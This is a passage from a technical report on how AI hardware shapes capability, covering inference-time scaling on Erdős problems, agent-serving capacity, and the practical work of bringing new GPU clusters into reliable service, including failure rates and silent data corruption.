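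Tuning models to popular benchmarks may also make the lag look shorter than it is. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months, which is consistent with this but could also mean that those skills need more compute.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues doesn't show that DeepSeek is unusually efficient. It estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, which is lower than its estimates for the other nine major developers, but the margin of error is so large that the true figure could easily be much higher or lower. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the models that shortened the lag were released.

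A developer well behind the frontier could gain more from copying published methods than from replacing its H100s. At 15-fold annual growth, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals about 10 months of progress, while the 2.5-fold gain from new chips equals about four. The leading developers already use most of these methods, so they would find it harder to match the gain from new chips by improving efficiency.

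## What faster and cheaper running adds to capability

The developer gains the 4 to 5 ECI points from extra training compute only when it finishes a new model. Until then, it can use the GB300s to let its existing model reason for longer, to have it attempt a problem several times and keep the best result, or to run many copies of it at once. On tasks where a program can check the result, these uses could at best double the existing model's time horizon, about as much as the extra training would.

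### Longer reasoning

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can put more calculation into a hard problem only by writing more tokens. Each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. With enough tokens, it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

A test from September 2026 shows what AI models can do with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four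 models solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, Astra solved five of the problems at least once. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list the cost of every solution, so one can count how many fall within a given budget:

| Budget per attempt | Successful attempts, out of 20 on the five problems | Different problems solved, out of 68 |
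|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2 | 1 |
| $200 | 6 | 2 |
| $300 | 10 | 2 |
| $400 | 11 | 3 |
| $500 | 12 | 4 |
| $700 | 13 | 5 |
| $1,400 | 14 | 5 |

Raising the budget from $300 to $700 adds three solved problems, and then doubling it adds none. These counts only roughly indicate how many problems Astra would solve under a strict limit, because it could see how much money it had left and paced its work accordingly.

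Speed also matters when there is a deadline. Astra's successful attempts took between 5 and 84 hours, and the one on problem 571 took 41. A GB300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth of an H100. If the model had written 2.4 times more slowly, that attempt could have taken 98 hours and exceeded the 72-hour limit.

### Several attempts at the same problem

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

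> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Here (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. If *p* is 10% and the developer has time for four attempts on its H100s, the chance of a solution is 34%. If the GB300s allow ten attempts in the same time, the chance rises to 65%. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, the same change raises the chance only from 0.4% to 1%.

The formula gives too high a result when *p* is a model's average score on a test. A model might score 10% because it solves half the problems 20% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts at each would then solve 45% of the problems, not 65%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved six of 48 difficult mathematics problems in each of two runs. If it had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, it should have solved about 11 different problems across the two runs.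 The total was eight, because it solved four problems both times.

The results were even more uneven on the Erdős problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 other problems all failed. If each of those 172 attempts had a 2% chance of success, the chance of them all failing would have been only 3%, so the average chance of success was probably below 2%. Repetition was most useful for the three problems that Astra solved in only some attempts. It solved problem 1 in two of four attempts, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each.

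Attempts by the same model also tend to fail for the same reason. If the model misreads the question or lacks a method the solution needs, further attempts will probably fail in the same way. A developer can reduce this problem by varying the instructions or using several models. Astra's successes also overlapped. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and its two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same.

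### What the extra Erdős solutions cost

Epoch AI's benchmark run cost about $37,000 and produced two counted solutions, while its total spending of more than $220,000 produced five. Epoch AI originally put the run at about $20,000. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, the failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra therefore had a larger budget than intended, and with it also solved problem 1, for $405, but Epoch AI didn't count that solution towards the score.

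The first $37,000 or so paid for three solutions. The remaining $180,000 paid for two more, at about $90,000 each, and nearly all of it went on failed attempts.

OpenAI's results look much cheaper. In August, the company announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per problem, compared with the $10,000 that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate from the $300 limit and Astra's 3% success rate. The problems differ, however, and OpenAI's figure covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success, but had not spent much on each and could spend much more.

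A better model can achieve more than repeated attempts with an old one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many from a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company gave about 4,000 problems to one unreleased model, mostly with a single prompt, and got 722 manuscripts. The model used an average of three hours' compute per solution found. One can't compare that figure with Astra's without knowing how many chips the model ran on or how much compute its failed attempts used.

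### Picking out the right attempt

Ten attempts are more useful than one only if someone can tell which is right. Lean makes this easy for mathematics, but writing a proof in Lean adds work. When an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. A model may therefore find a correct argument but fail the Erdős test because it can't write the argument in Lean.

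Human checking is slow. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with ordinary written proofs, had 30 experts review 39 submissions in its second round.

An unreliable checker can cancel out the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a model is right in 1% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are then right. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

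Where no checker exists, the developer can run the model many times and take the most common answer. This works if the model's errors are scattered and its right answers agree. If the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the answer right, adding more attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Votes are difficult to count for a business plan or an essay, since no two attempts will be the same.

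### Many copies at once

A developer can also give each copy a different task. A hundred copies can work for a hundred customers, or on a hundred problems, as OpenAI's model did in October. This multiplies the total amount of work done, but it doesn't help any single copy solve a harder problem.

Splitting one job between copies gains less, because some steps depend on earlier ones. If the copies can share 80% of a job and one of them has to do the rest alone, eight copies finish it 3.3 times as fast as one. No number of copies could finish it more than five times as fast. The copies also have to pass on what they have found without misleading each other. In the Erdős test, the model could delegate work to other copies and keep notes in a permanent memory. On an earlier benchmark of open conjectures, there was no difference in accuracy between that set-up and a basic agent.

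### The gain for the developer's existing model

Replacing the H100s raises bandwidth and arithmetic speed about 2.5-fold, so the existing model can make 2.5 attempts in the time one used to take. If the model is equally likely to go wrong at any point in a task, it succeeds 25% of the time on a task twice as long as its time horizon, the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt at the longer task succeeds is 44% with two attempts and 58% with three, so 2.5 attempts bring it to about 50%. This doubles the horizon, for example from ten hours to 20.

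That is an upper limit, since reaching it requires independent attempts and a perfect checker. If the model can't do half of the longer tasks at all and succeeds at the rest 50% of the time, 2.5 attempts per task raise its overall success rate from 25% to only 41%. If nobody can check the results, the gain could be close to zero.

Part of the gain also disappears when the developer switches to the model it trained on the GB300s. By the scaling law, that model should have 3.1 trillion parameters instead of 1.9 trillion. If both models are dense, each token takes 1.6 times as much reading and arithmetic, and the speed gain shrinks from 2.5-fold to about 1.5-fold.

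### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor, can gain more than 2.5-fold. An agent's text grows with every file it opens and every tool result, and most of that text stays the same from one step to the next. Running agents therefore involves work that peak FLOP/s doesn't measure. SemiAnalysis points out that operators have to send each conversation to chips that already hold its cache, move caches between chips quickly, and shift some of them to slower memory when the fast memory is full.

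Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. On this measure, a GB300 is worth eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory), while its peak 8-bit speed is about 2.5 times that of an H200.

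The large memory explains much of the difference. When Kimi K2.6 runs on texts of 262,000 tokens, a GB300 in a full rack has room for about 30 caches, while an H100 in an eight-chip server has room for fewer than two. Newer chips also score higher on the index because they have faster links and can do arithmetic in fewer bits.

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the world's agent capacity grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while its peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster because Blackwell chips provided a growing share of the compute. By mid-2026, they provided half of the world's peak compute but 73% of its agent capacity, so they could serve about 2.7 times as many agents per unit of peak compute as other chips.

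The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for how mature the software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate wouldn't change, but if new chips fall further short than old ones, the estimate of 4.6 is too high.

Measured results can differ even more between chips. Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on a system and measures how many agents it can run at once at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's figures for concurrent agents, which are 57.5 for a GB300 and 1.4 for an H200. That is a 41-fold difference, five times what the index implies. A very large model would leave an H200 server little memory for caches, which could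 explain such a low number. But Nvidia also has an interest in making its old chips look slow, so the index's eightfold difference is the safer estimate.

Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, so new supply is growing more slowly than the installed total did. The next step, from the GB300 to Rubin, should increase capacity per chip about 2.2-fold.

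### Whether supply keeps up with demand

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could have written at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. It compared the results with several rough indicators of demand:

| | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Supply with prompts of 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
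| Supply with prompts of 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| Supply with prompts of 128,000 tokens | 500 million |
| Demand at Google, including tokens read | 1.2 billion |
| Demand at all providers, including tokens read | 5 billion |
| Possible demand from software engineers | 200 million to 4 billion |

The last row assumes that the about 14 million engineers who use AI daily all use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly a million written tokens each per day. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6.

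Epoch AI estimates that supply for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year. The token counts for Google and for all providers have been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples every year, but the date of a shortage depends heavily on the starting point. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, demand overtakes supply after about five months if engineers' demand starts at 4 billion tokens per second, and after more than three years if it starts at 200 million.

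The growth rates are uncertain as well. Supply for long agent sessions grew 4.6-fold in the most recent year, faster than the 3.4-fold trend. Token counts combine small and large models, so a tenfold rise in tokens may need much less than ten times the hardware. Prices also changed over the period. Even so, supply would keep pace only if demand were growing less than half as fast as the indicators suggest.

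### What users notice when capacity runs short

Anthropic has reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. This is the clearest sign of rationing, since the company had to turn away work its models could do. In June 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* described a mismatch between supply and demand as a limit on the performance of AI tools. OpenAI unveiled its own inference chip, Jalapeño, that month. In November, Epoch AI's *Publications* still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply.

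An operator can also put more users on each rack, which slows everyone's answers. In spot checks, Epoch AI found speeds of about 30 to 35 tokens per second for GPT-5.5 and 40 to 45 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI treats 35 as roughly the slowest speed users accept, so operators have little room to go lower. These speeds vary a lot over time, and low speeds don't prove a shortage, because an operator may prefer to save money.

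The remaining option is to give most users a smaller model or let the large one reason for less time. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models in a shortage, while the largest are used for work that justifies a high price, such as coding. A user may then get worse answers by default even though the best model is as good as before.

Rationing also affects what the developer gains from its GB300s. If it uses all the new capacity to serve 2.5 times as many customers, none of them gets longer reasoning or more attempts. The existing model's time horizon doubles only for users who receive the extra compute.

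### The dispute over inference costs

The philosopher Toby Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how much inference costs will limit capability. Ord argues that a developer pays for gains from training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but pays for gains from longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. If each improvement requires many times more tokens, a model may be able to do a job that hardly anyone can afford to give it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) supports part of this argument, finding that much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models.

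Epoch AI agrees that a shortage would raise the price of the largest models, but it expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly, so most people would not lose abilities they already have. Prices have fallen fast enough to make this plausible. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports a newer Epoch AI estimate of 13-fold, based on the cost of answering a GPQA-Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25%. Epoch AI has also published a range of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

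These findings are compatible because they concern different costs. Suppose today's hardest feasible task needs $1,000 of inference. If the price falls 5- to 10-fold by next year, the same task will cost $100 to $200. But if next year's hardest feasible task takes ten times as many tokens, it will cost $1,000 to $2,000, which is no less than the hardest task costs today.

Ord's argument is therefore strongest for the newest abilities, and for the first year or so after a model gains them. It matters less where one success is valuable and easy to check. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest that $10,000 may be a modest price for solving an important open problem, and nobody has to pay it again once the proof exists. The argument matters more for an agent that needs $1,000 of reasoning for each routine office task, because its owner pays for every task.

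Better chips alone would lower prices too slowly to settle the dispute soon. Peak computing performance per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale explains a quarter or less of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price. The rest has to come from better models, more efficient software and competition between providers. If those gains slowed, the cost of long reasoning would fall much more slowly, and Ord's concern would apply to far more tasks.

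## Bringing new hardware into service

The developer's 100,000 GB300s add nothing to capability until they work reliably and run its software correctly. The developer must first install the chips and burn them in, then port its low-level code, compare results with the old system, do a small trial run, and bring the chips to full load. The extra training compute is worth about four months of progress, so if the new chips take four months to get working, the developer would have done about as well by starting the same run on its H100s.

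Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) gives an idea of how long new hardware takes to bring into service. It describes a cluster of 2,144 "early-life" accelerators, chips whose software and failure patterns are still immature. Microsoft put the cluster into use in April 2025, and by July it could train on 2,048 chips for 79 hours without interruption. Effective use of the cluster rose 7.9-fold to 94%, which implies a starting level of about 12%. A developer that moves from one Nvidia generation to the next can keep more of its software but has about 50 times as many chips to bring up. Three months is a cautious allowance for that move.

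### Installation and burn-in

Once technicians have connected the racks to power, cooling and the network, engineers run heavy test loads on them, a process called burn-in, so that weak parts fail before real work depends on them. New clusters need burn-in most. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a brand-new cluster and notes that faulty GPUs are more likely on such a cluster.

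Without burn-in, faults show up as jobs that crash almost immediately. Microsoft found that many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data, which suggested that some servers had been faulty from the start. It then began testing servers before running jobs on them.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on GB300s. Each new or repaired server had to pass a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that stressed its GPUs, processor and links, and the company also tested whole racks. The main job used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, and the company kept the other eight as spares for minor work. At that ratio, about 89,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips would take part in a training run.

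Some faults take much longer to appear than any acceptance test lasts. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the infrastructure company Lablup analysed a cluster of 504 Blackwell B200 GPUs. Over 55 days, one GPU replaced 254 worn rows of its memory with spare ones without reporting an error, and then its server stopped recognising it.

### Porting the low-level code

Kernels are small programs that carry out an operation, such as attention, on a chip. Engineers tune them to a particular chip, so a new generation of chips usually needs new kernels. A badly ported kernel can fail to run, run slowly, or return wrong numbers.

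A program that won't run on the new hardware is the easiest problem to notice. Early B200 users couldn't compile some programs because Triton, a tool for writing kernels, didn't yet support the version of Nvidia's software they needed. A program that runs slowly can be detected from the time each training step takes. Reflection AI found that one minor kernel occupied so much of the chip that it delayed messages to other chips, and replacing it cut the step time by 10%.

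Numerical errors are hard to trace because either a faulty kernel or a poor training recipe may cause a run to go badly. Microsoft found errors in attention, matrix multiplication and the handling of experts. One attention fault wasted only about 45 minutes of training but took four days to diagnose.

Reflection AI had a similar problem when it moved to Blackwell. FlashAttention-4, a widely used attention kernel, gave incorrect results for a design in which each attention unit handled 256 numbers per token. So the company changed the model's design to use 128, which more kernels supported and which didn't reduce quality in its experiments.

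To catch such faults, Reflection AI keeps a plain version of each important operation as a reference. An automated test gives the reference and the new kernel the same inputs, including extreme ones, and compares their outputs and the gradients used in training.

### Comparing results with the old system

Even when every kernel is correct, rounding makes the new system's results differ slightly from the old one's, because the two add numbers in different orders. The order matters more in shorter formats. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 256 and 512 come in steps of 2. If a chip starts with 256 and adds 1 a hundred times, rounding after each addition, it still gets 256. If it adds the hundred ones together first and then adds 256, it gets 356. Chips usually keep running totals in 32 bits to avoid errors this large, but smaller errors remain.

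The order of additions can also change with the batch size, because a kernel may split a long sum differently for eight users than for 200. The compiler, which translates the developer's code into instructions for the chip, can also change the results by merging operations or using 32 bits for some of them where the code specifies 16. Compilers also have bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of a certain size.

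To check new hardware for faults, Reflection AI trains the same model on the old and new systems, records the difference in loss at each step, and checks that the differences average zero. A nonzero average suggests a fault, because faults often shift results in one direction, while harmless rounding shifts them in both. GPUs of different generations can produce different random numbers from the same seed, so Reflection AI generates the starting parameters on the CPU to make them identical in both runs. It repeats the comparison at several model sizes.

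The test has to detect small changes in loss. By the scaling law, the swap to GB300s lowers the loss by only about 0.008, so a fault that raises it by that much cancels the gain. Suppose rounding makes the two losses differ by about 0.01 at a typical step. If the steps were independent, the average difference over 1,000 of them would be accurate to about 0.0003, and a shift of 0.008 would be easy to detect. In practice, an early difference carries over into later steps, so the comparison needs more steps or several runs.

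### A small trial run

Before using a whole cluster, Reflection AI runs the final software on a small part of it and compares the loss, time per step and peak memory with its forecasts. This catches wrong settings while using little compute.

Testing a few servers at a time can't catch problems that arise only at scale. On Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared when about 60 servers worked together, although tests on two to four servers had shown no sign of it. In the same project, training speed fell by 22% between 16 and 60 servers, until engineers changed how they divided the model. At one point, loading the data took over eight hours because the programs were blocking each other's access to it.

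Problems can also take time to appear. An early version of Microsoft's model trained normally for 25,000 steps before its loss shot up. The training recipe caused this, and smaller models didn't have the problem. A developer with 100,000 chips should therefore increase the size of its trials in stages and let at least one run for several days.

### Failures under full load

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s and counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

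Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 failures, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.) Automation handled nearly all the failures, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. The cluster spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

Newer runs can be compared by the number of interruptions per chip:

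| Cluster | Chips | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| Meta, later run | about 32,000 | 9.2 | 0.29 |
| Lablup | 480 B200s in training | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Reflection AI | 6,144 GB300s | 5.1 | 0.83 |
| Microsoft, first months | over 1,600 early-life chips | 5.5 | up to 3.5 |

The later Meta figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The table is based on an assumed eight chips per server. The counts aren't fully comparable because Lablup's includes runs that operators stopped themselves, and Microsoft's covers the whole cluster instead of a single job.

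Per chip, the two Blackwell clusters failed two to three times as often as Meta's. Blackwell may be less reliable, but the clusters' operators had also had them for less time, while Meta had had years to remove bad parts. Faulty GPU compute was once the most common cause of interruptions at Meta, but it had fallen to fourth place by the later run, after Meta became stricter about isolating malfunctioning chips. A few servers can cause many of the problems. On Lablup's cluster, operators excluded servers from large jobs when the servers had failed or seemed likely to fail, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

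Many failures don't look like crashes. When a network card failed in Reflection AI's cluster, a software fault kept the error from being reported, and the job hung until a timer stopped it. A slow server is even harder to notice, because it reports no error and only makes all the others wait. Lablup's operators found their slow server only by comparing speeds between sessions.

### What a failure costs

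A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters and of the running records used to adjust them. After a failure, the job goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. Failures can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average

> time lost per failure = half the checkpoint interval + restart time

Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint every 134 minutes for most of its run, so a failure should have erased 67 minutes of work on average. The measured average was 59 minutes. Loading the checkpoint and data took another 33 minutes, for a total of about an hour and a half. With a failure every 56 hours, the cluster lost 2.7% of its time this way.

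More frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but each one briefly interrupts training. The standard formula for the best interval is

> best interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

Saving took about 18 seconds and failures came 56.2 hours apart, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. Saving that often would have reduced the share of time spent saving and repeating work from 2.2% to 1.3%.

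With 100,000 chips, restarting becomes the main source of lost training time. At Reflection AI's failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GB300s would have a failure every 17 minutes, and Salpekar and colleagues report one every 18 minutes for Meta's largest clusters. Restarting those clusters took up to 10 minutes, partly because setting up the connections between chips takes longer in a larger cluster. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%, before subtracting time spent repeating lost work. If 100,000 chips failed only as often per chip as Meta's 32,000 did, there would be 50 minutes between failures and training would take up 80% of the time.

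Meta's solution relies on data parallelism. Only the group of chips that holds the affected copy of the model restarts, while the others continue with slightly less data per step. This shortens the stop to 3 minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant loss of model quality, although they tested this on only 256 GPUs.

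The 40% utilisation assumed for the developer's clusters is an average over the whole run, including these stops. If 80% of the time is useful, the chips have to reach 50% utilisation during that time to meet the average. If only 44% is useful, they would have to reach 91%, which is unrealistic.

A first training run on new hardware can lose a lot of time, as Reflection AI's did. After a restart, training resumed in about 10 minutes but took another 50 to get back to 95% of its normal speed. In the first four fifths of the run, 73% of the time went into steps that counted towards the final model. The share rose to 92% after the company improved its alerts, checkpoint timing and fault detection. If the developer had spent 92% of its training time on such steps with its H100s but only 73% at first with its GB300s, the initial gain from the swap would be 2.0-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

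Reflection AI's chips averaged about 14% of their 16-bit peak, counting the time lost to stops. At that rate, 100,000 GB300s would do less computation in 100 days than the H100s do at 40%. Nvidia's much higher speed on DeepSeek-V3 suggests that most of this gap comes from the model and its software, but a developer shouldn't assume that a new cluster will reach 40% before measuring it.

### Wrong results without an error

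In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. GPUs guard against many faults, for example with codes that detect changed bits in memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in unprotected circuits can still go undetected. The cause is usually a hidden defect that shows only under certain conditions or after long stress, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). A chip can therefore pass burn-in and start making mistakes months later.

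Meta attributed six of the 419 interruptions in Llama 3's training to silent corruption. In a later run, it traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including silent corruption, to seven servers. At the same rate per chip, a fleet of 100,000 chips would contain about 22 such servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Finding the cause took several hours to several days each time.

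These counts include only the corruption that Meta noticed. *TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect Gemini's training every one to two weeks. Corruption may cause a sudden rise in the loss, or it may make the finished model worse while the loss looks normal. The size of the first error doesn't reliably predict the lasting damage, since some large errors fade as training continues and some smaller ones don't.

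Meta finds bad servers by running the same short training job on many of them and comparing the results. It first turns off every optimisation that could change the order of calculation, so healthy servers give identical results and any difference points to a fault. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes a way to protect the training run itself that takes less computation. A program checks for suspicious updates and recalculates the latest step when it finds one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the developer's models.

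### Three faults that made Claude's answers worse

Errors can also reach users when the chips work correctly. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company fell short of that aim in August and September 2025.

Starting on 5 August, the first fault misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

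About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many people because each person sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests weren't independent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

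The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and code could contain obvious errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

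The third fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely next token. The model calculated probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some later operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could be excluded from the choice. Engineers added a workaround.

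In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote this code to solve the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. The program used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler fault made this method return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. It went back to the old code and then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

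Anthropic published shares of affected requests only for the routing fault, so the total effect is unknown.

Before each change, the company had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had tried the change on a small group. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. Benchmark scores are also too noisy to show a rare fault. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, it affects about four questions in a 500-question test. That lowers the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the one-point variation from rounding that Yuan and colleagues measured on a test of that size.

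User complaints were hard to diagnose because they described different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month. It has since added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and said it would test quality continuously on the systems that serve users.

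Reflection AI's attention fault, a comparable case from 2026, did less harm because the company found it in internal versions of Beam. Each fault depended on a particular configuration, so tests on other configurations could have passed.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips

Changing to another maker's chips means replacing kernels, compilers and communication software together. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. In August 2025, the Financial Times cited three unnamed sources as saying that technical problems during training had delayed the successor, R2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* relays the report that the team couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces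 Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) says DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, blamed unstable chips, slow links and immature software.

Inference is easier to move because a failed server affects only its own requests. Training needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and errors can build up in the parameters. DeepSeek's progress since then fits this pattern:

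- In April 2026, it released a preview of V4, a model adapted for Ascend. Huawei said its chips had done some of the training, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reports.
- In June, a team led by Huawei claimed to have adjusted all the parameters of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on about 1,000 Ascend chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was further training of a finished model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.
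- On 30 September, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of its kernels for attention, matrix multiplication and communication between experts.
- In November, a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites its unnamed industry sources).
- In December, DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

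Almost two years after R1, DeepSeek can run inference on Huawei's Ascend chips, but a full training run of a leading model on them is still only a reported plan. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) consider Huawei's software mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. The published kernels support this view, but only a completed V5 training run would confirm it. A developer that changes suppliers should allow a year or more before depending on the new chips for training, compared with about three months for a new generation from the same supplier.

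### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on new hardware, a developer should be able to confirm the following:

- Every server has passed at least two hours of tests at full load, and every rack has passed as a unit.
- Each kernel matches a trusted reference on ordinary and extreme inputs, in both outputs and gradients.
- When the old and new systems train the same model from the same starting point, the differences in loss average zero.
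- A finished model gives nearly the same token probabilities on both systems, at every batch size and text length that users will need.
- Speed, memory use and loss match the forecasts at each stage of a trial that grows towards full size and lasts several days.
- When an engineer disconnects a server on purpose, the job resumes from an intact checkpoint within ten minutes.
- Repeated runs with a fixed order of calculation give identical results on every server, and the developer has scheduled regular repeats.
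- The old hardware can take the work back until the new system has passed all of these tests.

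## How far hardware limits AI research

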